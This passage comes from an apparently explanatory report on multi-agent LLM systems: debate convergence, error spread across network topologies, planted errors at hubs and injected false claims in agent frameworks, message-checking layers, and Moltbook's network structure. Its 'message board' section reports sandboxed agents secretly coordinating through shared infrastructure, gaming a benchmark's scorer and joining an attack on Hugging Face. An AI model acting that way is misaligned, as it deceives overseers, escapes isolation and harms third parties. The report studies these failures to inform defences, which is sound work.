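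Reading the transcripts may not reveal which agreements are well founded. Batra and colleagues studied agents that changed their answers after reading their peers' messages. When interrupted right after reading the messages, before writing any reasoning, 49% to 65% of these agents already gave their new answer, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. Much of the reasoning in a debate may therefore justify a decision the agent has already made.

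Relations between agents can have a similar effect. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one experiment compared debates in which all relations were positive with debates in which all were negative. With positive relations, the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus was 43 percentage points higher, but the share of those consensuses that were correct was 8.5 points lower.

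Three-agent debates usually settled on the initial majority's answer, but a correct majority can still lose. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, ran groups of 32 agents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and assigned their starting answers. Even when 75% of agents started with the right answer, the right side won only 28% to 45% of episodes. From tests on single agents, Fukushima had predicted that a wrong consensus would be impossible once agents read fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages on average. The prediction failed because the wording of each claim biased the model towards one answer before it read any messages. Once the calculation included this bias, it reproduced the outcomes. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no detectable bias of this kind.

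### Planted answers at the hubs

In an early experiment with larger teams, Regan, Gournail and Oka (*Problem-Solving in Language Model Networks*, 2024) had 25 GPT-3.5 agents debate 100 high-school mathematics questions for four rounds and then vote. Teams on random networks were right 68.2% of the time, about the same as teams on the complete network (67.7%), but used less than a quarter of the input text. Teams on heavy-tailed networks, where a few agents are hubs, were right 64.8% of the time, hardly better than agents that only reread their own answers (63.9%). The hubs may have lowered accuracy, but the heavy-tailed networks were also sparser than the random ones, and the experiment used only three of each.

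The researchers then made two agents in the heavy-tailed networks argue for an assigned answer throughout and excluded them from the vote. When these were the two best-connected agents, accuracy was 88.1% if the assigned answer was right and 43.8% if it was wrong. When they were at the edge of the network, the assigned answer made almost no difference, with accuracy at 65.7% if it was right and 64.9% if it was wrong.

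Averaging over runs with right and wrong hubs would hide this 44-point difference in accuracy. Single agents were right about half the time, so hubs that shared an ordinary agent's answer would be right in about half of runs. Average accuracy would then be about 66%, the mean of 88.1% and 43.8%, which is close to the 64.8% without planted answers.

Regan and colleagues suggested putting stronger models at the hubs, and later results from Das and Roy and from Han and colleagues support this for cases where the operator can tell which agents are more accurate. Others have since planted errors at the hubs of commercial agent frameworks. Regan and colleagues also proposed using agreement to measure confidence, because the 2024 teams agreed more when they were right than when they were wrong. But the comparison by Batra and colleagues shows that debate makes agreement a weaker signal, because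 it also increases unanimity on wrong answers.

### When more links prevent agreement

Agents in denser networks do not always agree faster. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents whether their feelings about green energy were positive because of its financial benefits. They used one complete network and nine others in which every agent had 19 links. They ran each network ten times, for up to 25 rounds per run.

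When 80 agents started at "yes" and 20 at "no", a lattice linking agents to their nearest neighbours reached consensus in every run, after 4.8 rounds on average. The complete network and two others never reached consensus. Two networks with strong go-betweens reached it in four and five of their ten runs, taking more than 14 rounds on average when they did. When 80 agents started at "no" instead, all ten networks reached consensus in every run within about five rounds.

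The agents' thresholds probably explain this pattern. When single agents were tested on this question, those that had said "yes" typically switched when about 55% of their peers disagreed, but those that had said "no" switched only when about 95% did. In the complete network, each of the 20 "no" agents sees 81% of its peers disagree, which is too few to make it switch, so the split persists. With 19 randomly chosen neighbours, about 8% of the "no" agents would have at least 18 neighbours that say "yes". These agents are likely to switch, which makes others more likely to switch and can start a threshold cascade. When the majority says "no", almost all the "yes" agents are past their threshold, so topology hardly matters.

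### Averages and individual runs

The average belief across runs can stay constant even as individual runs diverge. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises an argument by Choi and colleagues that debate among identical agents with equal access to information leaves their expected belief unchanged from round to round. The voter model has a similar property, yet each of its runs ends with every agent right or every agent wrong.

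Few of the studies can show whether this happens in real teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which compares debate with isolated self-correction, is unusual in listing the accuracy of every run.

| Study | What it reports about variation |
|---|---|
| Das and Roy | a plot of individual runs, and confidence intervals from resampling questions |
| Han and colleagues | means of ten runs, with standard errors below 9 points |
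| Regan and colleagues | means over three repeats, and the distribution of agreement over questions |
| Batra and colleagues | the share of questions on which all agents are wrong together |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | the share of runs that reach consensus |
| Fukushima | the share of episodes that the right side wins |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | the accuracy of each of three runs |

A team's accuracy can be similar from run to run even when its answers to individual questions vary widely. *The Cost of Consensus* reports a standard deviation between runs of at most 4.8 points, and many of those runs covered 100 questions. If a team had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its total score would still have a standard deviation of only 5 points.

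Mean accuracy leaves the same ambiguity. A team that is right on 82% of claims might answer the same 82% correctly in every run, or it might have an 82% chance of being right on each claim in each run. The standard deviation of the outcome for a given claim is zero in the first case and 38 percentage points in the second. Running the team several times and taking a majority vote would remove most of the errors in the second case and none in the first. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to publish how often the team answered each claim correctly across repeated runs, separately for each topology.

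## Errors passed along in multi-agent software frameworks

The agents in a deliberating team all answer the same question, so each can compare its answer with the others'. Software frameworks more often divide a task between agents. Each agent then builds on the others' work, which it may not check, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### How one agent's output becomes another's premise

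Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks, which they set up in three designs:

- In a chain (LangChain and MetaGPT), roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer work in a fixed order. Each reads what earlier roles produced, and nothing flows back.
- In a star (CrewAI and LangGraph), a manager or supervisor hands out work, collects the results and decides what happens next. The workers communicate mainly through this hub.
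- In a mesh (AutoGen and CAMEL), all the agents read and add to one shared conversation, which makes it a complete network.

The same framework can be run with different network topologies. *ST-EVO* classifies AutoGen as a star, but Xie and colleagues ran it as a group chat.

In their definition, an agent adopts an error if its output states the error or depends on it. Suppose an architect wrongly writes that a program needs an outdated version of a software library. An engineer who writes code for that version without repeating the claim has still adopted the error, but a search for the claim's wording would miss it.

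### When an error grows

The spread model of Xie and colleagues is a one-contact contagion, in which a single neighbour can pass on the error. It has two constants. The adoption rate β is the probability that an agent adopts the error from one source in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent with the error drops it in one round. If si(t) is the probability that agent i has the error in round t, then:

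si(t+1) = (1-δ) × si(t) + (1-si(t)) × [1 - product over all sources j of (1 - β × sj(t))]

The first term covers agents that keep the error. The second covers agents that do not have it yet and adopt it from at least one source. While the error is rare, the square bracket is roughly β times the sum of the sources' probabilities, and the error grows if:

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. It measures how much the links multiply a rare error in each round.

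- In a complete network of five agents, each agent has four sources. If every agent has the error with probability s, the sources add about 4βs to each agent's probability, so ρ is 4.
- In a star of five agents, suppose the hub has the error with probability 2s and each worker with probability s. The four workers add 4βs to the hub's probability, and the hub adds 2βs to each worker's. Both additions are 2β times the agent's own probability, so ρ is 2.

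For a network of n agents, ρ is n-1 if the network is complete and √(n-1) if it is a star. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, each round multiplies the prevalence of a rare error by 1 - 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 in the five-agent star, so the error dies out. In the complete network of five agents, the factor is 1 - 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3, so the error spreads.

In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because an error can never return to an agent that passed it on. The criterion therefore never predicts growth, even though a single error can travel all the way down the chain. It shows whether feedback can sustain an error, not how many agents the error will reach.

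Xie and colleagues estimated the constants from groups of five agents, running 20 trials of five rounds on each network. They used a meaningless code word to represent the error.

| Network of five agents | ρ | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Average share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| one-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| complete | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

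The fitted curves follow the data closely, but the criterion adds little here because, with recovery rates this close to zero, almost any network that contains a loop meets it. The low rates are unsurprising, since agents have no reason to reject a code word. The adoption rate also differs widely between networks, so a value measured in one cannot be applied to another. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk. The criterion also describes only the average spread, not how much runs differ.

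*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) replaces the single adoption rate with measurements of how each agent responds to errors in its input, and combines them along the route the messages took. In that model, the damage depends on the topology, where the error enters, and which agent's output the user reads.

### One planted error in six frameworks

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent in each team of three or four a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In star-shaped workflows, the first agent was the hub. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs.

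In the chain networks, the error spread one step at a time. In the stars, it passed straight to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

Outcome variance was zero in those five frameworks because every run contained the error. In normal use, outcomes vary with whether such an error occurs. If it occurs in 2% of runs and always spreads, all agents have it in those runs and none have it in the other 98%.

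However, the notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, which agents tend to treat as authoritative. The experiment therefore shows what happens after one agent has accepted an error. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. When they stated it plainly, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting, but in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems.

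The disguised claim got through in at least 77% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it got through in 32% to 52%. LangGraph and CrewAI both use a star topology, but in LangGraph the claim got through in at least 98% of runs. Two systems with the same topology can therefore have very different risks of passing along errors.

### Errors that start at the hub or at a worker

Xie and colleagues also varied where the error started in the two star frameworks.

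| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at the hub | Infection rate, error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

The hub's position explains only part of the difference they attribute to it. In the early phase of their model, an error at the hub of a four-agent star has about 1.7 (√3) times the effect of an error at a worker. The model also assumes that the hub adopts workers' errors as readily as they adopt the hub's. At the adoption rate fitted to the star, a worker's error would soon reach the hub and then the other workers.

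Modeling a hub that checks its workers requires two adoption rates: the probability u that the hub adopts a worker's error, and the probability d that a worker adopts the hub's error. In a star with four workers, β × ρ becomes √(4ud), which is 1.34 if u and d are both 0.67. If checking lowers u to 0.05, β × ρ falls to 0.37, even though workers are still as likely to adopt the hub's errors.

Some of the workers' errors may never have reached the hub. One worker is 25% of a four-agent team, so if the 9.7% infection rate is an average share of agents, even the worker with the planted error often did not use it. LangGraph's supervisor chooses which worker acts next and may not have called on that one. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence of good checking than it appears.

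### Two measures of error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, favours central coordination. It compared single agents with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, all with similar computing budgets. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned and checked work. Members of decentralised teams debated one another, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct exchanges between workers.

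Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two different quantities:

- The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's failure rate.
- The trace-level measure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

The task-level column below comes from the average success rates.

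| Design | Tasks solved | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, slightly above most of these values. On either calculation, 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents already fail 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

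The measures differ because a team can waste a lot of work on errors and still solve nearly as many tasks. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other coordination measures, the trace-level factor had no statistically significant effect on success (p = 0.66). It is more useful for estimating wasted work than the risk of failure.

The final step joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so independent errors could not cancel. The agents' poor result is therefore consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes a majority vote.

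Checking reduced particular kinds of error. Centralised teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 24.1% and 16.8% for independent teams. But their overall success rate was no better than a single agent's, and it depended heavily on the task. Relative to a single agent's, it was 81% higher on financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects in parallel, and 50% lower on a planning game, where each step depended on the one before.

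### Why a hub can both block and spread errors

The two studies mostly concern different errors. The centralised teams did well because an orchestrator could catch its workers' mistakes, while the star frameworks failed completely when the mistake started at the hub. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes both cases. An error may stay local if the orchestrator checks workers' results against independent evidence, but it becomes global if the orchestrator sends all of them the same false premise. An orchestrator can also lose correct findings by summarising them badly.

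Suppose a hub and four workers each make a serious error in 2% of runs, independently of one another. If every error spreads to every agent, the system is wrong in 9.6% of runs. If the hub catches 90% of the workers' errors, that rate falls to 2.8%. Even if the hub catches all of them, its own 2% error rate remains. To go lower, an operator has to make the hub more accurate or have something else check its output.

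A limited budget is sometimes better spent on strong workers than on a strong hub. On web-browsing tasks, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. In fact-checking, however, Han and colleagues found that a weak hub clearly lowered accuracy. The results may differ because the browsing workers had to find the information, while the fact-checking hub made the final decision.

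### Redundant agents and divided work

Adding agents can raise or lower a system's reliability, depending on whether they repeat the same work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) contrasts teams of agents with the classical theory of circuits built from unreliable parts. In those circuits, several components compute the same value, so correct ones can outvote a faulty one. In a typical hierarchy of agents, the workers do different subtasks and the final result needs all of them, so no duplicate result is available to correct a mistake.

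The table shows how often five agents fail as a group if each is right 90% of the time.

| | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| all five do the same task and vote | 0.9% | 10% |
| each does a different, necessary part | 41% | 10% |

Correlated errors make a committee's vote less accurate, but they make a team that divides a task more reliable, because errors that occur in the same runs spoil fewer runs in total. Mixing different models to reduce correlation is therefore a sensible precaution for a committee, but it can slightly increase the failure rate of such a team.

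*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves that dividing work into n independent subtasks multiplies the failure rate by at most n, and by less if a hub detects errors. In the example, the 41% failure rate is 4.1 times a single agent's 10%. If a hub catches and fixes three-quarters of the errors, the rate falls to 12%, or 1.2 times a single agent's.

Agents that do the same task can also receive correct answers from one another, which the one-contact model ignores. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six agents check simple facts for ten rounds while one of them spread misinformation. The other five agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 67% in a star, from 94% to 80% in a complete network and from 93% to 84% in a chain. In a one-contact contagion, the complete network would lose at least as much accuracy as the star because extra links only add exposure to the error,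 but here the extra links also carried correct answers. On mathematics problems, accuracy ended between 83% and 86% in all five networks tested, so the ranking on simple facts may not apply to other tasks.

Even a chain can reduce errors if each agent revises the whole answer. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) scored unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third. Agents corrected 35% of the tracked claims and made 7% worse. They also deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15%, and factual accuracy fell from 79% to 77%.

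Part of the improvement reflects which model held each position. GPT-5.3, which had the weakest average score of the three, always came first in these chains, and Llama 3, which had the strongest, always came third. But in other chains where GPT-5.3 came last, it scored about 0.33 instead of 0.42, so revision does seem to help.

Another option is to give no agent a job that the others depend on. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, in which agents read one another's findings from a shared store. A group of seven working agents solved 19.4% of tasks with or without an eighth agent that failed at every step. The eighth agent published nothing, so the test shows that the group can cope with missing work but doesn't show whether it can cope with false claims in the store.

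Hierarchies have an advantage that He calls integrity. A worker's context (the text it works from) disappears when the worker finishes, but the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, and so do any errors in it. Suppose a task produces N findings and the hierarchy has k tiers. Each agent then receives about N^(1/k) items, and if each item is wrong with probability ε:

probability that the top agent's context is free of errors = (1-ε)^(N^(1/k))

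If an agent has a 2% chance of error on each item it reads, a single agent that reads 100 findings has a 13% chance of making no errors, while a top agent that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance. But summarizing loses information. One estimate, based on records of real agent runs, is that a second tier keeps only 54% of the findings that would otherwise reach the top, partly because about one instruction in sixteen to a worker is off target.

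The gain in integrity depends on the workers filtering out errors. The formula gives a summary of ten findings the same 2% error rate as a single finding. If the workers pass on every error, the probability of an error-free context is again 13%. He also acknowledges that the formula is too strict because it counts any error at the top as a total failure, when one wrong fact often does little damage.

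### The growing burden of late correction

An undetected error becomes harder to fix as agents build on it. When Xie and colleagues intervened at different steps of a workflow, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0 "polluted rounds" of erroneous material at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. By then, the error can be built into the choice of sources, the structure of the code and the criteria for judging the result, so a correction conflicts with all of them. This resembles the rising cost of switching in Arthur's market.

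The measure counts the work that a correction would have to undo. It is evidence that this work grows, but not that the error becomes locked in, because it does not show whether the agents accept the correction.

Records of failed runs suggest that errors often surface late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failures to their origins and finds a median of five recorded steps between an error and its first visible symptom. In one set of runs, agents carried a misread observation for a median of 8.5 steps and a fabricated fact for a median of 5.

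In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence that the agents could have used to correct the error but did not. The orchestrator noticed a problem in 41% of them but did not respond effectively. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the orchestrator succeeds.

### Checking messages on the way

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks messages between agents without changing the network. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender to rewrite. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts can pass with a warning or go through a check against outside evidence, which takes more computation.

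The table averages results over three frameworks and three ways of presenting a false claim. A usable output also has to complete the task.

| Method | Output free of the false claim | Output usable and free of it | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| layer, uncertain claims pass with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| layer, extra checks on hubs' uncertain claims | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
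| layer, extra checks on all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

Adding extra checks only to hub agents protected the system nearly as well as adding them to every agent, with about half the overhead. AGrail blocked most false claims but usually prevented the agents from finishing their work, so a low infection rate alone can make a safeguard look better than it is.

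Detecting false claims helped little unless the layer could also block them. When Xie and colleagues switched off blocking, only 3% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without the layer. The orchestrator in Magentic-One had a similar weakness. The layer may also work less well outside these tests, which used tasks with known answers and a purpose-built knowledge base for the extra checks.

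The layer slows the spread of an error but doesn't fully stop it. In the LangGraph star, the setting that uses the fewest resources cut the average share of agents reached from 80% to 18%, and the growth margin, β × ρ - δ, from 0.65 to 0.12. Because the margin is still positive, a rare error still grows, but by about 12% per round instead of 65%. At that rate it doubles about every six rounds, which is slow enough for a short workflow but could be too fast for agents that work together for hundreds of rounds.

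## Who talks to whom in large open agent populations

In a software framework, a developer decides which agents exchange messages, but on an open platform links form as agents read and answer one another, so researchers have to measure the network to find out whether hubs appear. Most of the data come from Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topic communities, and people are only supposed to watch.

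### Agents that write to many and agents that many read

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) maps the site's first twelve days, with 15,083 active accounts, 20,040 posts and 192,410 top-level comments. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection of posts from the first week and also counts replies to comments. In both networks, a link runs from the agent that writes a comment to the agent that receives it.

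The degrees are heavy-tailed. In Li and colleagues' network of 22,021 agents, the median degree was 5, the mean was 19, and the largest was 16,879, or about three-quarters of the population.

However, influence probably flows mainly against the direction of these links. An agent that comments on a post has usually seen it, while the post's author may never see the comment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) followed the site for 40 days and found that 91% of authors never returned to threads they had started. An agent's influence therefore depends more on how many others comment on its posts than on how many posts it comments on.

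By that standard, the hubs are much smaller. In the data of Price and colleagues, the busiest commenter wrote to 3,473 other agents, but no agent received comments from more than 423, which is about 0.4% of the network's links. If influence were proportional to incoming links, the most influential agent would have a weight of 0.4%, compared with 50% for the centre of a star, and the network would be equivalent to at least 250 independent opinions. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. On the same assumption, the effective number of independent opinions would be at most a little over a third of the number of agents.

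*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also finds that a few agents wrote a very large share of the comments, but that no agent gained lasting dominance as a recipient.

Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes. This seems to show a different pattern, but upvotes are a poor measure of who reads whom. One post had 886,840 of them, nearly five times the number of active agents (about 185,000) counted in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October), so many votes must have come from accounts that did nothing but vote, or from automated repeat voting.

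### Brief contact, mostly in one direction

Reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways. Price and colleagues put it at 1%, Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3%, Li and colleagues at 12.9% and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) at 19.7%. The 1% figure is partly an artefact, because Price and colleagues could collect only top-level comments and at most 100 per post. All four figures are below the 22% to 60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human platforms.

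The rule that influence is proportional to degree assumes mutual links, so it is only a rough guide here. Models of repeated averaging or copying also assume that agents stay in the conversation. Half of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data were active for less than two and a half minutes, and 46% acted only once, although accounts that appeared late in the data had little time to do more. Moltbook therefore seems more vulnerable to a popular post misleading many readers at once than to agents slowly converging on one agent's opinion.

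Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 Moltbook accounts up to 31 July. Only a quarter of the accounts had ever commented, and those averaged 390 comments each. Compared with Reddit over a similar period in 2008, Moltbook stood out for its prolific commenters. In groups of three accounts, one account commented on the other two without a response from either much more often on Moltbook than on Reddit. Two accounts commenting on the same third one, a sign of widely read authors, was more common on Reddit.

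Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, measured how unequally accounts took part in discussion threads. The Gini coefficient was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on which suspicious accounts they removed. It was 0.37 for contacts between people at a conference and 0.21 for a sample of Reddit threads. They say they cannot tell whether the agents or the site's design caused the difference.

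### How many accounts people directed

Counting agent accounts overstates the number of independent participants. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If agents with the same owner share a model and instructions, their errors may be almost perfectly correlated. In the extreme case, the 1.5 million agents would provide only about 17,000 independent opinions.

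The flaw also let people post as any agent, including the most widely read. Passaro and colleagues found that committed agents are most effective at the hubs, so popular accounts could be especially useful to an attacker.

Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many Moltbook agents people were directing. Agents normally check the site on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person's prompts would make the timing less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. A 44-hour shutdown tested this method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall.

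The test suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but it does not show that people wrote or requested the accounts' posts. Irregular timing can also come from a script that posts in bursts. Lu and colleagues found that 98,504 of 174,458 accounts had made several consecutive posts less than a second apart, which no person could do by hand. The 54.8% therefore probably includes many automated accounts.

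Some of the hubs may also have shared an operator. In Ning Li's data, four accounts whose activity was coordinated to within a second wrote 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. A map of the first week could therefore show one operator as four major hubs, and it would soon be out of date.

### Which results follow from the set-up

Lu and colleagues ran experiments with 22 language models to test how hub dominance changes as groups grow. The agents discussed a proposed norm that they should state their confidence and number their arguments. In the star condition, the researchers divided all but one of the agents into groups of four, and the remaining agent joined every group's discussion thread. In the comparison condition, the researchers divided all the agents at random into threads of five.

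Lu and colleagues scored how equally the members of a thread took part in threads overall. The score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of threads each member joined, so it is 1 if they all joined the same number. The gap in this score between the two conditions grew from 0.089 with 8 agents to 0.275 with 24, 0.565 with 50 and 0.661 with 100. The researchers take this as support for the hypothesis that hub dominance intensifies as agent populations grow.

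The grouping rule alone produces the two largest gaps. With 100 agents, the hub joins 25 threads per round and everyone else joins one. In a typical thread, the five counts are therefore 25, 1, 1, 1 and 1:

- The hub differs from each of the four others by 24, so the differences between pairs add up to 96.
- The Gini coefficient is this sum divided by the number of members times the total count, or 96 / (5 × 29) = 0.66.
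- In the comparison condition everyone joins one thread, so the coefficient is 0 and the gap is 0.66.

The same calculation gives 0.565 for 50 agents. Programs that posted random text would have produced the same result, and the gap would keep growing towards 0.8 in larger groups. The reported gaps for the smaller groups are lower than calculated, but they also barely varied between models. To find out whether hubs emerge, an experiment would have to let agents choose which threads to join.

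Whether agents adopted the norm did depend on what they wrote, so this part of the experiment measures the models' behavior. Under the same conditions, almost no agents running GLM-5 ended up supporting the norm, while almost all those running GPT-5.4 did. Dhayalkar likewise found that changing the model affected a group's beliefs much more than changing the network did.

Lu and colleagues also ran 1,040 simulations in which agents followed fixed rules instead of using language models. When agents met in groups of three and 10% of them supported a norm at the start, runs ended with either about 1% or about 96% support, and none ended between 30% and 70%. This all-or-nothing outcome did not appear when agents met in pairs. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of topology, because the rules differed along with the group sizes. One supporter could persuade an agent in a pair, whereas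 an agent in a larger group needed a majority.

### An instruction file as a hub

The strongest common influence on Moltbook may be the site's instruction file rather than any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that agents using the standard set-up download the same file every 30 minutes and carry out its steps. A single edit could therefore reach far more agents than any post. The researchers used archived copies to trace six changes in the site's instructions. Posts per day fell by half after a redesign of the file in early March. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the file's checklist. These are before-and-after comparisons on one site, so other events may have contributed.

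Suppose every agent in a DeGroot model gives 5% of its weight to a fixed file and the rest to other agents. Each round then reduces the combined weight of the agents' starting opinions by 5%, so it halves about every 14 rounds, or every seven hours if a round takes 30 minutes. The file eventually has all the influence, even though a diagram of who comments on whom would not include it.

The feed that lists new posts is another shared resource. Ning Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents came from discovering new posts rather than from mentions or direct messages. The rule that orders the feed therefore helps determine which agents become hubs.

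Agents that share a memory or tool can all repeat its errors, much as workers in a software framework repeat a mistake made by their hub. For example, if five agents work separately but take the same wrong figure from a faulty database, they will all repeat the error.

### The message board of July 2026

A shared resource can connect agents that have no intended links. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents ran in separate sandboxes and were not supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use shared infrastructure as a message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the incident led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

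METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's agent tests with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. According to the report's figures, which software developer Simon Willison highlights on his weblog, 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 each on average. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the tests.

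Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a common way to cheat on the benchmark, and that they then worked together for several days to get the scoring system to accept such cheating. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this work, and about 700 agents joined it.

A board can spread an approach faster than private messages can. If every agent that knew of an approach told one other agent per round, the approach would need at least 11 rounds to reach 1,200 agents. A single post can reach them all in one round. But the board may not explain all the similarity in their behaviour, because agents that run on the same model and face the same task can arrive at the same idea independently. Comparing these agents with others that never used the board would help separate the two causes.

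A diagram of the intended links would have shown 1,200 unconnected agents. With the board added as a node, it becomes a star with 1,200 links. However, the board has no opinion of its own, so its effect depends on which messages the agents read. Suppose each agent posts one estimate, then reads ten and adopts their average:

- If each agent reads ten estimates at random, the group's average is worth about 1,090 independent opinions. The board then works almost like a complete network.
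- If all the agents read the same ten, for instance because those are at the top of the page, the average is worth only ten.

The links to the board are the same in both cases, so to know how concentrated influence is, an operator needs a record of what each agent read as well as a list of who had access.

### One history of each population

These observations show how agent populations are structured but not how much their outcomes vary, because each population has only one history. Moltbook has no parallel copies like the eight worlds of the Music Lab experiment. The earliest quarter of accounts in Price and colleagues' data received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter received 1.9. The early accounts had more time to collect votes, and they may also have been better or luckier. If the site started again, the same accounts might rise to the top, or different ones might.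 Comparing successive weeks cannot show which would happen, because each week starts with the accounts, posts and reputations of the week before.

The July incident likewise counts as one run, although it involved 1,200 agents, because they all shared a board. It shows that isolated agents can find a common channel and organise joint projects through it, but not how often they will. The investigators studied that week because something had gone wrong, so to estimate the probability they would also need records of similar tests in which nothing happened.

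## Estimating and reducing the chance that a whole system fails together

A company that runs its own agents can test them repeatedly, whereas an open platform has only one history to study. The company can also estimate the chance of a joint failure from two simpler measurements: how often each agent errs and how strongly the agents' errors are correlated.

### Twenty reviewers

Suppose twenty agents review each change to a company's software, and the majority decides whether to accept it. Each agent misjudges 5% of changes, and a wrong majority needs at least 11 errors. If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly k errors is:

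P(k) = (number of ways to choose k agents from 20) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20-k)

Adding this up for k = 11 to 20 gives 0.00000000054, or about one wrong decision in two billion.

Now suppose changes differ in difficulty. Each change has its own error rate, which applies to all twenty agents and varies between changes according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, use this beta-binomial model for repeated answers from one language model. The mean is a/(a+b) and the pairwise correlation is 1/(a+b+1). For a mean error rate of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.3:

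- a + b = 1/0.3 - 1 = 2.333, so a = 0.05 × 2.333 = 0.117 and b = 2.217.
- The probability that nobody errs is the product of (b+i)/(a+b+i) for i = 0 to 19, which is 0.747.
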